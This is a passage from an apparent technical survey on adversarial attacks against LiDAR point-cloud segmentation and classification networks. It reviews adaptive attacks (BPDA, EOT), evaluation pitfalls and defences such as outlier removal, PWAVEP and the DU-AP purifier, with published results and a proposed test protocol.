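∇ₓ E[L(F(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(F(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓ L(F(tₖ(x)), y)

where t₁, …, t_K are K separate draws. The attacker puts this average into the PGD update in place of the single gradient. They need to know how the defence draws its random numbers, but not which numbers it will draw.

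A defence may delete a random half of the points before segmentation. If an attack computes the gradient from a single random draw, the deleted points have zero gradient, so each PGD step updates only half the cloud. Using 25 draws per step reduces the chance that a given point is deleted every time to about one in 33 million, but requires 25 gradient computations per step instead of one.

When a defence involves a long computation, Athalye and colleagues write the input as x = h(z), choosing h so that the defence leaves h(z) unchanged. The attacker can then search over z and does not have to compute a gradient through the defence.

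### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient obfuscation:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random changes within the budget produce adversarial samples where gradient-based attacks find none.
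- A larger budget does not do more damage.

Two of these signs appear in the LiDAR-SHIELD tests of LENet, even though LENet has no defence. The black-box Square Attack outperformed PGD, and on SemanticPOSS, raising PGD's ℓ∞ budget from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the mIoU only from 29.1% to 28.8%. The signs show that an attack is weak, whatever the cause, and the likely cause here is PGD's small step size.

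A defence that shows none of the five signs may still obfuscate gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested a defence that adds random noise inside an image classifier and that had passed all five checks. Under PGD with a budget of 2/255, a ResNet-50 classifier scored 65.4% without the noise and 70.3% with it. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 draws, the noisy network scored 62.7%, which is lower than the network without noise. With a budget of 4/255, the classifier scored 50.9% without noise, 60.6% with noise, and 44.5% with noise when the gradient was averaged. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checks, but warn that even this may not reveal every case of gradient obfuscation.

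### Adaptive attacks on point-cloud defences

*On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) applied these ideas to two published defences for single-object classifiers, DUP-Net and GvG-PointNet++. The tests used ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 classes, with coordinates scaled to between −1 and 1.

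DUP-Net works in three stages. It first computes each point's average distance to its two nearest neighbours and deletes the point if this distance exceeds μ + 1.1σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the cloud. A network called PU-Net then adds points to fill out the surface, and PointNet classifies the result. Only the deletion stage is non-differentiable. At each step of their attack, Sun and colleagues ran this stage to see which points survived, then computed the gradient through the other two stages for those points.

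The test used Carlini and Wagner's attack on 250 objects to make the model predict a chosen wrong class. For each object, the attack tried ten weights for the penalty on the size of the change, with up to 500 steps per weight.

| Part of DUP-Net that the attack took into account | Accuracy of DUP-Net | Mean ℓ₂ size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.3% | 0 |
| PointNet only | 84.5% | 0.77 |
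| PointNet and PU-Net | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| All three stages | 0.0% | 1.62 |

DUP-Net's original evaluation used the attack that ignores both added stages, which explains why the defence looked nearly perfect. The defence did force the successful attack to make changes about twice as large, but it did not help against PGD. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, PointNet's accuracy was 7.1% on its own and 5.4% inside DUP-Net. DUP-Net's accuracy fell to 2.1% at a budget of 0.025, 0.8% at 0.05 and zero at 0.075. On an object one metre long, a budget of 0.05 lets each coordinate change by up to 2.5 centimetres.

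GvG-PointNet++ tries to detect which parts of an object an attacker has changed. From the features of each local region, it predicts the centre of the whole object, and it discards regions whose prediction is more than 0.08 from the true centre. The defence's original evaluation used PGD to raise only the classification loss. Sun and colleagues also tried a combined loss

L_adv = L_class − β · L_centre

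where L_centre measures the error in the predicted centres and β is a weight. Raising L_adv makes the network misclassify the object while the predicted centres stay accurate, so the defence does not discard the altered regions. A third version raised L_centre alone, which makes the defence discard so many regions that too little remains to classify the object.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the original loss reduced accuracy to 5.4%, the combined loss to 2.2% and the centre loss to 0.0%, so the original loss had already defeated most of the defence. The difference between the original and combined losses was larger with ℓ₂ budgets. When the root-mean-square change per coordinate was limited to 0.08, the original loss reduced accuracy to 25.2% and the combined loss to 7.5%. With a limit of 0.32, the figures were 15.4% and 2.1%.

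Sun and colleagues report attack success rates of 100% against both defences. Against GvG-PointNet++, the attacks reached 100% only with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.05 and above, and no ℓ₂ attack reduced its accuracy to zero. The ℓ∞ attacks took 200 steps, each a tenth of the budget, while the ℓ₂ attacks took 50 steps, each one fiftieth of the budget. The same choice of step size as in the ℓ₂ attacks probably weakened PGD on LENet, so a better search might have removed the last few per cent of accuracy.

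The same paper shows how much the number of attack steps matters. Sun and colleagues trained nine versions of PointNet on adversarial samples, each combining the features of all points in a different way. The version that takes the median had the highest accuracy under a one-step attack (77.6%) and the lowest under a 200-step attack with momentum (14.5%). Its accuracy under PGD was still falling after 1,000 steps, while that of the other versions usually levelled off after about 200.

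### Thousands of labels at once

An attack on a segmentation network can also fail because it concentrates on points the network already misclassifies. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, explain why this happens with photographs. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the correct class's logit is p − 1. A correctly classified pixel with p = 0.9 therefore contributes a gradient of size 0.1, while a misclassified pixel with p = 0.01 contributes 0.99. The misclassified pixel influences the attack about ten times as much, although the attacker gains nothing more from it.

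Croce and colleagues built three attacks that avoid this. One leaves mislabelled pixels out of the loss, and another uses a loss whose gradient fades as a pixel becomes more wrong. The third also leaves out mislabelled pixels but divides each remaining pixel's loss by the number of pixels in its class, so it targets mIoU. On one of their own robust networks, with a perturbation budget of 12/255, two earlier segmentation attacks reduced accuracy to 56.6% and 45.3%, and mIoU to 26.4% and 15.8%. Taking the best of the three new attacks reduced accuracy to 28.1% and mIoU to 5.5%.

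The same argument applies to point clouds wherever an attack sums cross-entropy over the points. An attack can instead weight each point inversely to the size of its class. If road has 1,000 times as many points as pedestrians, each pedestrian point then gets 1,000 times the weight of a road point, so the large classes no longer dominate the sum. Such an attack would also test whether the ground classes are really the most vulnerable to perturbation, which Mahima and colleagues left open.

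Testing a defence with several different attacks is better than testing it with one strong attack. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks on 22 image networks trained for robustness and kept the worst result for each image. No single attack was the strongest on every network.

Halmosi and colleagues also found that overall scores can hide failures on objects. Under attack, one network trained entirely on adversarial samples correctly labelled 46.2% of all pixels but only 9.1% of those outside the background, so most of its apparent robustness came from the background. Many of the networks that kept some robustness were more robust on large regions than on small objects. Street scans have a similar imbalance, with road and buildings taking the place of the background.

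### Available test tools

Three public tools each cover part of what a test needs. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides an adversarial benchmark for classifiers only. It runs eleven attacks on eight networks, using ModelNet40 objects of 1,024 points. One attack adds 100 points, one deletes 200, and nine move points within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.16. The attacker generates every sample on a separate PointNet, without any knowledge of the defence.

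Ji and colleagues chose this black-box setting for their benchmark because real attackers often lack access to the network, but the setting can make a weak defence look useful. A filter that deletes outlying points raised the average accuracy from 67.1% to 75.2%. Yet the same filter, with the same settings, is the first stage of DUP-Net, which failed completely once the attacker took that defence into account. The benchmark is more useful for finding attacks that a defence does not cover. When the attacker had already deleted points, for example, the filter lowered PointNet's accuracy slightly, from 59.6% to 57.9%. Ji and colleagues also propose a training method that mixes several kinds of attack, and they advise testing every defence on many attacks and networks.

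Robo3D, which Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, introduced, does cover LiDAR segmentation, but it tests natural corruption. It simulates fog, wet ground, snow, motion blur, missing beams, interference from other LiDAR sensors, missing reflections from dark vehicles, and a change of sensor, each at three levels of severity. The corruption error for one type compares a network's errors with those of MinkUNet:

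CE = 100 · Σ(1 − mIoU) / Σ(1 − mIoU of MinkUNet)

The sums run over the three levels, and the mean corruption error averages CE over the eight types. MinkUNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. On SemanticKITTI, CENet scores 103.4 and FIDNet, another range-view network, scores 113.8. A second measure, the resilience rate, is the share of clean mIoU that remains under corruption.

Good results on natural corruption do not imply robustness to attacks. Robo3D simulates motion blur by moving every point a random distance. Two versions of Cylinder3D, with corruption errors of 70.9 and 61.7, handle this much better than MinkUNet. This resistance did not protect Cylinder3D when Mahima and colleagues moved the points deliberately.

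LiDAR-SHIELD is the only one of the three that attacks segmentation networks. The network runs as a separate service in its own software environment, and the toolkit reaches it through three web endpoints. The /info endpoint returns details such as the number of classes and the input shape, /forward returns predictions for a scan, and /gradient returns the input gradient for PGD. To connect a new network, the user writes one function that loads it.

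Gkillas and colleagues compared three range-view networks on SemanticKITTI, using PGD with an ℓ₂ budget of 6:

| Network | mIoU before attack | mIoU under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| LENet | 64.7% | 46.9% |
| CENet | 61.7% | 44.3% |
| FIDNet | 60.8% | 44.1% |

Each network lost 27% to 28% of its starting mIoU, so the test hardly separates them. For LENet, Gkillas and colleagues also report an mIoU of 50.1% with an ℓ₂ budget of 3 and 41.7% with a budget of 9. With ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.5, mIoU was 43.9% and 34.7%. All these runs used the same small PGD steps, so they probably overstate robustness. The researchers ran Square Attack only on LENet.

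The toolkit's segmentation attacks change only the range image. Its attacks that move, add or delete points in 3D are only for object detectors. The toolkit therefore cannot test a point-based segmentation network against the attacks of Mahima and colleagues, or any segmentation network against extra objects by the road.

The three endpoints could also be used to test a defence, although Gkillas and colleagues report results only for undefended networks. The user would put the defence and the network behind the same service, and Square Attack would work on the combination without changes. For PGD, the user would have to build BPDA or EOT into the /gradient endpoint. Otherwise, PGD would run into the same obfuscated gradients as other gradient-based attacks.

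### A test protocol for segmentation defences

The table lists what a convincing test of a segmentation defence should include, with the basis for each item in the last column. Items marked "Argument" follow from the reasoning in this section and the weaknesses of the attack studies, not from a published protocol.

| Test | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack | Attack the defence and the network together, using BPDA for non-differentiable steps and EOT for random ones | Athalye and colleagues; Sun and colleagues |
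| Gradient-free attack | Run Square Attack or a similar method on the whole system and compare it with PGD | Athalye and colleagues; Gkillas and colleagues |
| Thorough search | Use several losses, keep the worst result for each scan, and add steps until the score stops falling | Croce and colleagues; Halmosi and colleagues; Sun and colleagues |
| Several budgets | Increase the budget until the network fails, and state it in metres or colour levels | Athalye and colleagues for the increase; argument for the units |
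| Clean performance | Report scores without an attack, with and without the defence, on the same scans | Popovic and colleagues for the comparison; argument for using the same scans |
| Per-class scores | Report the IoU of every class and the mIoU averaged over single scans | Halmosi and colleagues for the average over scans; argument for listing every class |
| Hidden objects | Try to give one object a chosen wrong label, and report how many of its points receive it | Xu and colleagues for undefended networks; argument for defences |
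| Unseen attack types | Move, add and delete points, including in ways that the defence's designers did not plan for | Ji and colleagues for classifiers; argument for segmentation |
| Running time | Measure the time per scan on stated hardware, with and without the defence | Argument |

The test for hidden objects should include small and distant ones. A filter that deletes isolated points could remove part of a distant pedestrian even without an attack. The success rate should therefore appear next to the share of the object's points that the defended network labels correctly on the clean scan. Deleted points should count as errors, as in the tests by Mahima and colleagues.

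A defence built to remove small changes should also be tested on unseen attack types, such as objects placed in the scene and fully generated scans. Robo3D is a useful additional test, because a filter that treats snow or fog as an attack could make the network perform worse in bad weather.

Running time limits both the defence and the test. The simulated LiDAR data in LiDAR-SHIELD contain ten scans per second, which leaves 100 milliseconds per scan for the defence, the segmentation network and everything that depends on the labels. A purifier that takes a second per scan could clean recorded data but not protect a moving car. In testing, an attack with 40 steps and 25 random draws per step needs 1,000 gradient computations per scan. If that takes too long for a full dataset, a thorough attack on a few hundred scans is more informative than a weak attack on all of them.

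## Filtering and resampling the input

The defences that use the fewest resources change the point cloud before the network processes it. They leave the network unchanged, and some need no training. Researchers designed almost all of them for single-object classifiers, which need only enough remaining points to recognise the shape. In segmentation, every point needs a label, including the ones a filter deletes.

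### Random sampling and outlier removal

Simple random sampling deletes a set number of points at random. It can work if the attack depends on many precisely adjusted points, because deleting some of them may break the attack while a clean object keeps its shape. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) used random sampling, noise and rounding to detect adversarial objects. Detection still worked against an EOT attack aimed at it, but it does not recover an object's correct label.

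Statistical outlier removal is the first stage of DUP-Net. In its general form, it computes each point's mean distance to its k nearest neighbours,

dᵢ = (1/k) · Σⱼ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖

and deletes the point if

dᵢ > μ + α · σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of dᵢ over the cloud, and α sets how strict the filter is (1.1 in DUP-Net). Suppose μ is 2 centimetres and σ is 0.5, so the threshold is 2.55 centimetres. If an attacker lifts one point 3 centimetres off a flat surface, its distance to neighbours 2 centimetres away grows to √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 centimetres, and the filter deletes it. If the attacker lifts it by only 1 centimetre, the distance is about 2.2 centimetres and the point stays.

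The threshold depends on the distances within each cloud, so the filter also deletes points from clean scans. If the distances followed a normal distribution, α = 1.1 would remove about 14% of the points in any cloud.

Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, tested outlier removal with k = 10 and α = 1 on PointNet, using objects from 16 ModelNet40 classes. Under an iterative gradient attack, the filter reduced the error rate from 74.2% to 16.2%. When the attack limited each point's movement to the average spacing between neighbours, the filter reduced the error rate from 45.2% to 10.9%. On clean objects, it lowered accuracy by 2.6%. These attacks used PointNet's gradient and did not account for the filter.

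Liu and colleagues state that the filter assumes that points on a natural shape lie evenly across its surface and that any outlier must therefore come from an attack. This is reasonable for points sampled from computer-designed objects, but not for LiDAR scans, whose points spread out with distance.

### Restoring density and shape

Outlier removal thins the cloud, so DUP-Net follows it with an upsampling network. *DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports that on PointNet the defence eliminated 83.8% of attacks that shift points, 50.0% of attacks that add points, and 9.0% of attacks that delete 200 points. The last figure is low probably because deletion creates no outliers to remove, and the upsampler cannot determine what was in a gap. DUP-Net failed completely against an attack designed for it, as the previous section described.

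*IF-Defense* (2020) also begins by removing outliers, but then moves the remaining points. It uses an implicit function, a network that estimates whether a location in space lies inside the object, and takes the boundary between inside and outside as the surface. An optimiser then adjusts the points' coordinates using two loss terms, one that pulls points towards the estimated surface and one that pushes each point away from its nearest neighbours to spread them evenly. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) compares defences on an object with 200 points deleted. Outlier removal left a sparse cloud, DUP-Net a much denser one, and IF-Defense a smooth and nearly uniform one. For attacks that delete the most important points, *IF-Defense* reports classification accuracy on PointNet 20.02% higher than earlier defences.

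### The test on indoor scenes

Xu and colleagues tested random sampling and outlier removal on ResGCN-28, using their own colour attacks on 100 S3DIS clouds. Random sampling deleted 50 of the 4,096 points in each cloud. Outlier removal used k = 2 and measured distance in both position and colour.

| Attack | Filter | ℓ₂ size of the change | Accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | None | 6.50 | 42.06% | 30.13% |
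| Bounded | Random sampling | 6.57 | 46.06% | 36.18% |
| Bounded | Outlier removal | 6.56 | 46.88% | 36.92% |
| Unbounded | None | 4.30 | 6.85% | 3.79% |
| Unbounded | Random sampling | 6.22 | 10.54% | 5.70% |
| Unbounded | Outlier removal | 9.44 | 41.48% | 29.86% |

Neither filter brought accuracy near the 85.9% that ResGCN-28 normally reaches. Random sampling was unlikely to, because deleting 50 points leaves 98.8% of the cloud and nearly all of the perturbation. ResGCN-28 gathers 16 neighbours for each point, and there is about an 82% chance that the nearest 16 all survive, so most points keep the same neighbours they had in the attacked cloud. The gain of four percentage points may partly be chance, since the bounded attack starts from a random perturbation and its results vary greatly between clouds. Tests on classifiers often delete far more points, such as 500 of 1,024. Xu and colleagues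 did not test whether deleting that many would help in a scene, where half the points would be left without labels.

Outlier removal did little better against the bounded attack. Xu and colleagues do not say how they scored deleted points. If they excluded these points from the accuracy calculation, deleting about 420 mislabelled points would raise accuracy from 42.06% to 46.88% without correcting any labels. It is an extreme case because it assumes every deleted point was mislabelled, but the filter could well delete that many points.

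The 35-point gain against the unbounded attack is too large to explain this way, because the filter would have to remove more than 80% of the cloud. The filter did help the network label more points correctly. But the rows are not strictly comparable. Xu and colleagues adjusted the attack's settings to make the changes closer in size, but the change was still more than twice as large with outlier removal as without a filter. They suggest that larger changes are more likely to count as outliers. If so, the filter may be much less useful against an attack that keeps its changes small.

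Xu and colleagues added colour to the distance because a filter that measures only position cannot counter a colour attack. The attack moves no points, so every dᵢ stays the same and the filter deletes the same points as it would from the clean cloud. The remaining points keep their altered colours.

A colour change need not create an outlier. If an attacker makes a whole patch of wall slightly redder, the points in it stay as close to one another in colour as before, and only those at the edge of the patch stand out. The smoothness term in the unbounded attack already penalises each point's distance to its 10 nearest neighbours, which is almost what outlier removal measures. An attacker who expects the filter could give this term more weight.

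*PointCA* (2022) found the same ranking in shape completion, another task that needs more than one label per object. It attacked networks that fill in the missing parts of a scanned object and tested three filters at various settings. Statistical outlier removal worked best and random sampling worst, but most of the networks still made very large errors with every filter.

### From objects to scenes

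A classifier can ignore deleted points, but a vehicle's segmentation system still has to label them. The simplest remedy is to copy the label of the nearest remaining point. This works in the middle of a wall but fails where outlier removal deletes the most points. For example, the nearest remaining point to an isolated point on a thin pole may belong to the ground. Copying also spreads errors if the attack has already changed the labels of the remaining points.

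DUP-Net's upsampler adds points that have no correct label to score against. It also generates only positions, while ResGCN-28 needs colours too. Copying colours from nearby points would also copy any adversarial changes to those colours. The added points could still help the network recognise a surface, provided the software reports labels only for the original points.

IF-Defense has other problems with scenes. A street has no single inside and outside, and a LiDAR sensor captures only the side of a car that faces it. The term that spreads points evenly would also counteract the scan's natural drop in density with distance, and could push points across the gap between a pedestrian and a wall.

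Thin and distant objects also resemble outliers. With a horizontal step of 0.2 degrees, neighbouring points on a surface facing the sensor are 3.5 centimetres apart at 10 metres and about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres. Most points in a scan are close to the sensor and keep μ low, so a single threshold for the whole scene removes a larger share of the distant points. In *MIRAGE*, a study of attacks on LiDAR object detectors, Parsons and Li (2026) warn that aggressive outlier removal or downsampling removes some of the few points that represent distant pedestrians and cyclists. They infer this from the points' sparsity and did not measure it. A threshold that depends on distance from the sensor would reduce the problem, but it would also let an attacker move distant points farther before the filter removes them.

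Outlier removal also misses some of the attacks that matter most on the road. Zhu and colleagues placed cardboard and signs beside a parked car, and these objects produce clusters of points. With k = 2, a point needs only two close neighbours to pass the filter, so most of a cluster would remain.

Scale is also a problem. Parsons and Li note that DUP-Net, IF-Defense and similar methods were built for objects of a few thousand points, while a driving scene has about 100,000. Comparing every pair of points takes about a million distance calculations for an object of 1,024 points and 10 billion for the scene. A spatial index avoids most of these comparisons, so outlier removal can still be fast. IF-Defense is harder to speed up because it optimises the position of every point in each scan.

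### An attack without outliers

The medial-axis attack shows that filters can fail even on single objects, and even when the attacker does not take them into account. In *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025) use a network to convert an object's points into 128 spheres that fit inside it, each with a centre, a radius and learned features. The attack changes these values to mislead a classifier, and a second network generates eight points from each sphere, for a new cloud of 1,024 points. At every step, the attack switches off the changes to a random half of the spheres so that the result does not depend on only a few of them.

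Changing one sphere moves a whole patch of surface together, so few points are separated from their neighbours. The table shows the success rates of attacks on PointNet, using ShapeNet-Part objects and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.45. 3D-Adv is an early attack that adapts Carlini and Wagner's method to point clouds, and AOF mainly changes the object's coarse shape.

| Defence | 3D-Adv | AOF | Medial-axis attack |
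|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random sampling (500 points deleted) | 6.3% | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Outlier removal | 0.4% | 39.4% | 71.6% |
| DUP-Net | 0.6% | 32.5% | 63.7% |
| IF-Defense | 0.6% | 7.1% | 42.0% |

A defence tested only on 3D-Adv would look almost perfect. The medial-axis attack succeeded about as often on PointNet++ and another classifier, DGCNN, and IF-Defense was again the most effective of the four filters. Results for a fourth classifier, PointConv, are less reliable because its ShapeNet-Part figures for all four filters are identical to DGCNN's, presumably through a copying error.

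However, the budget is very large. If the objects have coordinates between −1 and 1, as is common, the attack could change each coordinate by almost a quarter of the object's width. The attack also penalises the overall distance from the original shape, so most changes are probably smaller.

Filters were more useful when the attacker did not have the target network. Samples made on PointNet fooled PointNet++ in 54.1% of cases without a defence, 17.7% with outlier removal and 12.5% with IF-Defense. Tang and colleagues attacked only classifiers. Their method generates a new set of points, so in a scene it would also need a way to assign each new point one of the original labels.

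### Filtering by frequency

*PWAVEP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter for attacks that leave no obvious outliers. The filter links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and treats the x, y and z coordinates as three signals on the resulting graph. Low-frequency changes to these signals, such as bending a chair's back, vary gradually from neighbour to neighbour, while high-frequency changes, such as roughening its surface, jump back and forth.

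Li and colleagues argue that attackers who want to go unnoticed will prefer high frequencies. The earth mover's distance, a common measure of visible change, is the least movement that turns one cloud into the other. For a perturbation of fixed size, their upper bound on this distance is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the lowest frequency in the perturbation. When they added perturbations of equal size in ten frequency bands, the distance fell as the frequency rose.

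Removing all high frequencies would blur real edges as well, so PWAVEP selects the points to change:

1. It computes wavelet coefficients, which measure how strongly the coordinates vary around each point at several scales.
2. It runs the classifier, treats the predicted class as the correct one, and computes how strongly the loss depends on each high-frequency coefficient.
3. It adds a term (dᵢ − d̄)², where dᵢ is the point's mean distance to its neighbours and d̄ is the average over the cloud, so that isolated points also score highly.
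4. It ranks all points by this score. For the 9% below the top 1%, it sets the most influential high-frequency coefficient to zero and reconstructs the cloud.
5. It deletes the top 1%.

The method needs no training and no clean data. Li and colleagues tested it against five attacks, using four classifiers and two datasets. The table shows accuracy for PointNet++ on ModelNet40. The low-pass filter is a simpler baseline that removes all frequencies above a fixed limit.

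| Attack | No defence | Outlier removal | Low-pass filter | PWAVEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eidos | 0.0% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 89.8% |
| GeoA3 | 1.3% | 61.6% | 80.2% | 85.1% |
| GSDA | 3.4% | 81.9% | 84.0% | 89.1% |
| HiT-ADV | 0.0% | 70.9% | 72.0% | 82.1% |
| SI-ADV | 0.9% | 71.1% | 78.4% | 83.7% |

PWAVEP had the highest accuracy in 29 of the 40 combinations of attack, classifier and dataset. Its lowest accuracy was 66.5%, for PointNet under HiT-ADV. It lowered accuracy on clean objects by about 1%.

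These results partly reflect the choice of attacks. Plain outlier removal restored accuracy to between 62% and 82% in the table, which suggests that the adversarial samples were fragile. An attack designed to be invisible may stop soon after the label changes, so a small disturbance may be enough to change it back. Li and colleagues did not test AOF or the medial-axis attack, which change the coarse shape and leave less high-frequency noise to remove. They also report no attack designed to get past PWAVEP.

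### Adapting PWAVEP to scenes

Speed is probably not the main obstacle. An exact frequency analysis takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points, but PWAVEP approximates it with polynomials, so its running time grows almost linearly. For 100,000 points, the graph has at most 2 million links, which the software processes 30 to 50 times for each signal. Computing the gradient adds a forward and a backward pass through the segmentation network for each scan, before the final pass on the cleaned cloud.

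The score would need a new loss. A sum over all points would mostly reflect road and buildings, so if an attacker hid one pedestrian, the affected points might not score in the top 10%. Computing the loss separately for each region or predicted object could help, although the predictions that define these regions may be wrong.

The fixed percentages are also unsuitable. In a scene of 100,000 points, PWAVEP would delete 1,000 points and smooth 9,000 even without an attack. A distant pedestrian may consist of only a few dozen points, so these changes could remove or distort it. An attack on the whole scene can change every point, but the filter would target only 10% of them. A threshold on the score would let the number of filtered points vary with the scan. The isolation term would have to compare each point with others at a similar distance from the sensor, because otherwise the filter would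 delete points from distant objects more often.

PWAVEP also filters only coordinates, so it would leave altered colours on every point it does not delete. Colour and reflected intensity could be added to the graph as signals, but lane markings, signs and posters have sharp edges that look like high-frequency noise. Poles, kerbs and the outlines of people cause the same problem in the coordinates. Smoothing the highest-scoring points instead of deleting them would at least keep every point in the scan, so the network could label each one.

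## Learned purification before segmentation

A purifier is a network meant to undo the attack by processing the whole input before segmentation. The filters above follow fixed rules about what a normal surface looks like, while a purifier learns this from examples. DU-AP (deep unrolled adversarial purification) appears to be the only purifier for LiDAR segmentation. Researchers have developed purification much further for single objects, mostly with diffusion models.

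### The DU-AP objective

Gkillas and colleagues designed DU-AP for range-view networks and tested it against their own attack on the range image. Given an attacked range image Yₙ, DU-AP looks for the image Y that makes this sum as small as possible:

½ · ‖Yₙ − Y‖² + λ · R(Y) + μ · ‖∇ₕY‖²

Each ‖·‖² is a sum of squares over all pixels, and λ and μ are weights. The first term keeps Y close to the input, so it still shows the same scene. R is a regulariser, a function that is low for images that resemble normal scans. A network learns the effect of R from data, so R has no written formula. The last term penalises differences between horizontally neighbouring pixels.

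The last term suits roads and walls, where the distance changes gradually from pixel to pixel, but not the edges of objects. If a pedestrian 20 metres away stands in front of a wall 30 metres away, the distance jumps by 10 metres between neighbouring pixels. Because the penalty squares each difference, this jump adds as much to the penalty as 100 jumps of one metre. Empty pixels would have the same effect if the image stores them as zeros. The learned part of DU-AP has to preserve the edges of objects.

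### From an optimisation problem to a network

The sum is hard to minimise directly because R and the other terms all depend on Y. Half-quadratic splitting gives R its own copy of the image, B, and adds a term that keeps the two copies close:

½ · ‖Yₙ − Y‖² + λ · R(B) + (b/2) · ‖B − Y‖² + μ · ‖∇ₕY‖²

DU-AP then alternates between two steps:

1. The data-consistency step keeps B fixed and moves Y a short way downhill: Y ← Y − η · [(Y − Yₙ) + b · (Y − B) + μ · P⋆Y]. Here η is the step size, and P⋆Y is a learned convolution that compares each pixel with its horizontal neighbours. The convolution wraps around, since the left and right edges of a range image are next to each other in the scene.
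2. The denoising step keeps Y fixed and looks for a B that is close to Y and has a low R. A small convolutional network G does this in one pass: B ← G(Y).

Suppose an attacker has changed a pixel from 20 to 21 metres, and both its neighbours are still at 20. Y starts at 21, and the denoiser's estimate B is 20.2. Let b = 1, μ = 0.1 and η = 0.5. The first term in the bracket is zero, the second is 0.8, and the third is 0.1 · (2 · 21 − 20 − 20) = 0.2. They sum to 1.0, so the new value is 21 − 0.5 · 1.0 = 20.5. In later steps, the first term pulls the pixel back towards the attacked value, and the other two pull it towards 20.

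The paper's update formula has bB where the objective requires b(Y − B). The printed term would push Y away from the denoised image, so it is probably a misprint.

A conventional solver repeats the two steps until the image stops changing. Gkillas and colleagues instead fix the number of rounds at five and treat each round as a layer of one network, a technique called deep unrolling. They call the network explainable because each layer matches a step of the optimisation. However, nearly all of its parameters are in G, an ordinary convolutional network.

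Gkillas and colleagues report that DU-AP has 0.05 million parameters, compared with about 4 million for LENet, the segmentation network it protects. Their description of G implies a larger number. G has five layers of 64 filters, each 3 × 3 pixels. A layer that connects 64 channels to 64 channels has 64 · 64 · 9 ≈ 37,000 weights, so the three middle layers alone would contain 0.11 million. DU-AP is small by either count, but G processes every pixel of a 64 × 1,024 image five times, which takes roughly 37 billion multiplications per scan. Gkillas and colleagues say that DU-AP can run in real time but do not report a running time.

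### Results on driving scans

Gkillas and colleagues compared DU-AP with two other defences. One retrains LENet on adversarial samples, using a method that *Towards Improving the Anti-attack Capability of the RangeNet++* (Zhou, 2022) proposed for another range-view network. The other, ATOP, is a purifier with 5 million parameters, designed for camera images. It is based on a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The table shows mIoU in per cent, and the last column gives the share of the lost mIoU that DU-AP recovered.

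| Dataset and budget | No attack | No defence | Retraining | ATOP | DU-AP | Loss recovered by DU-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticPOSS, 3 | 52.7 | 39.8 | 44.9 | 45.8 | 47.1 | 57% |
| SemanticPOSS, 6 | 52.7 | 36.5 | 43.1 | 44.5 | 46.0 | 59% |
| SemanticPOSS, 9 | 52.7 | 34.4 | 43.2 | 43.8 | 45.1 | 58% |
| SemanticKITTI, 3 | 64.7 | 50.1 | 56.4 | 58.7 | 60.9 | 74% |
| SemanticKITTI, 6 | 64.7 | 46.9 | 55.7 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 70% |
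| SemanticKITTI, 9 | 64.7 | 41.7 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 57.5 | 69% |

On SemanticPOSS with a budget of 3, the attack lowered IoU from 52.7 to 39.8, and DU-AP raised it to 47.1, restoring 7.3 of the 12.9 points lost, or 57%. Gkillas and colleagues say that DU-AP consistently restores over 60% of the lost IoU, but this is true only on SemanticKITTI. ATOP recovered 47% to 51% of the loss on SemanticPOSS and 59% to 63% on SemanticKITTI. Retraining recovered between 40% and 50% in all six tests.

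DU-AP had the highest mIoU every time, but its lead over ATOP was only 1.3 to 2.2 points, and Gkillas and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs. They also do not say which attacks or budgets they used to train DU-AP, so it may have been trained for the same three budgets used in the test.

The attack used to test DU-AP was probably weak, since the undefended SemanticKITTI scores are identical to those from the small-step PGD attack in LiDAR-SHIELD. A stronger attack would lower the undefended scores further, and nobody knows how much of that larger loss DU-AP would recover.

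The results also differ greatly between classes. The next table gives the IoU in per cent for seven of the 13 classes in SemanticPOSS, with a budget of 6.

| Class | No attack | No defence | Retraining | ATOP | DU-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 76.5 | 67.1 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 74.3 |
| Rider | 27.1 | 11.1 | 14.7 | 16.3 | 20.4 |
| Car | 78.7 | 41.7 | 67.1 | 52.8 | 54.7 |
| Bike | 55.0 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 52.9 | 54.2 |
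| Sign | 23.1 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Trash bin | 42.2 | 1.6 | 12.2 | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Stone | 28.2 | 3.1 | 24.6 | 16.4 | 15.3 |

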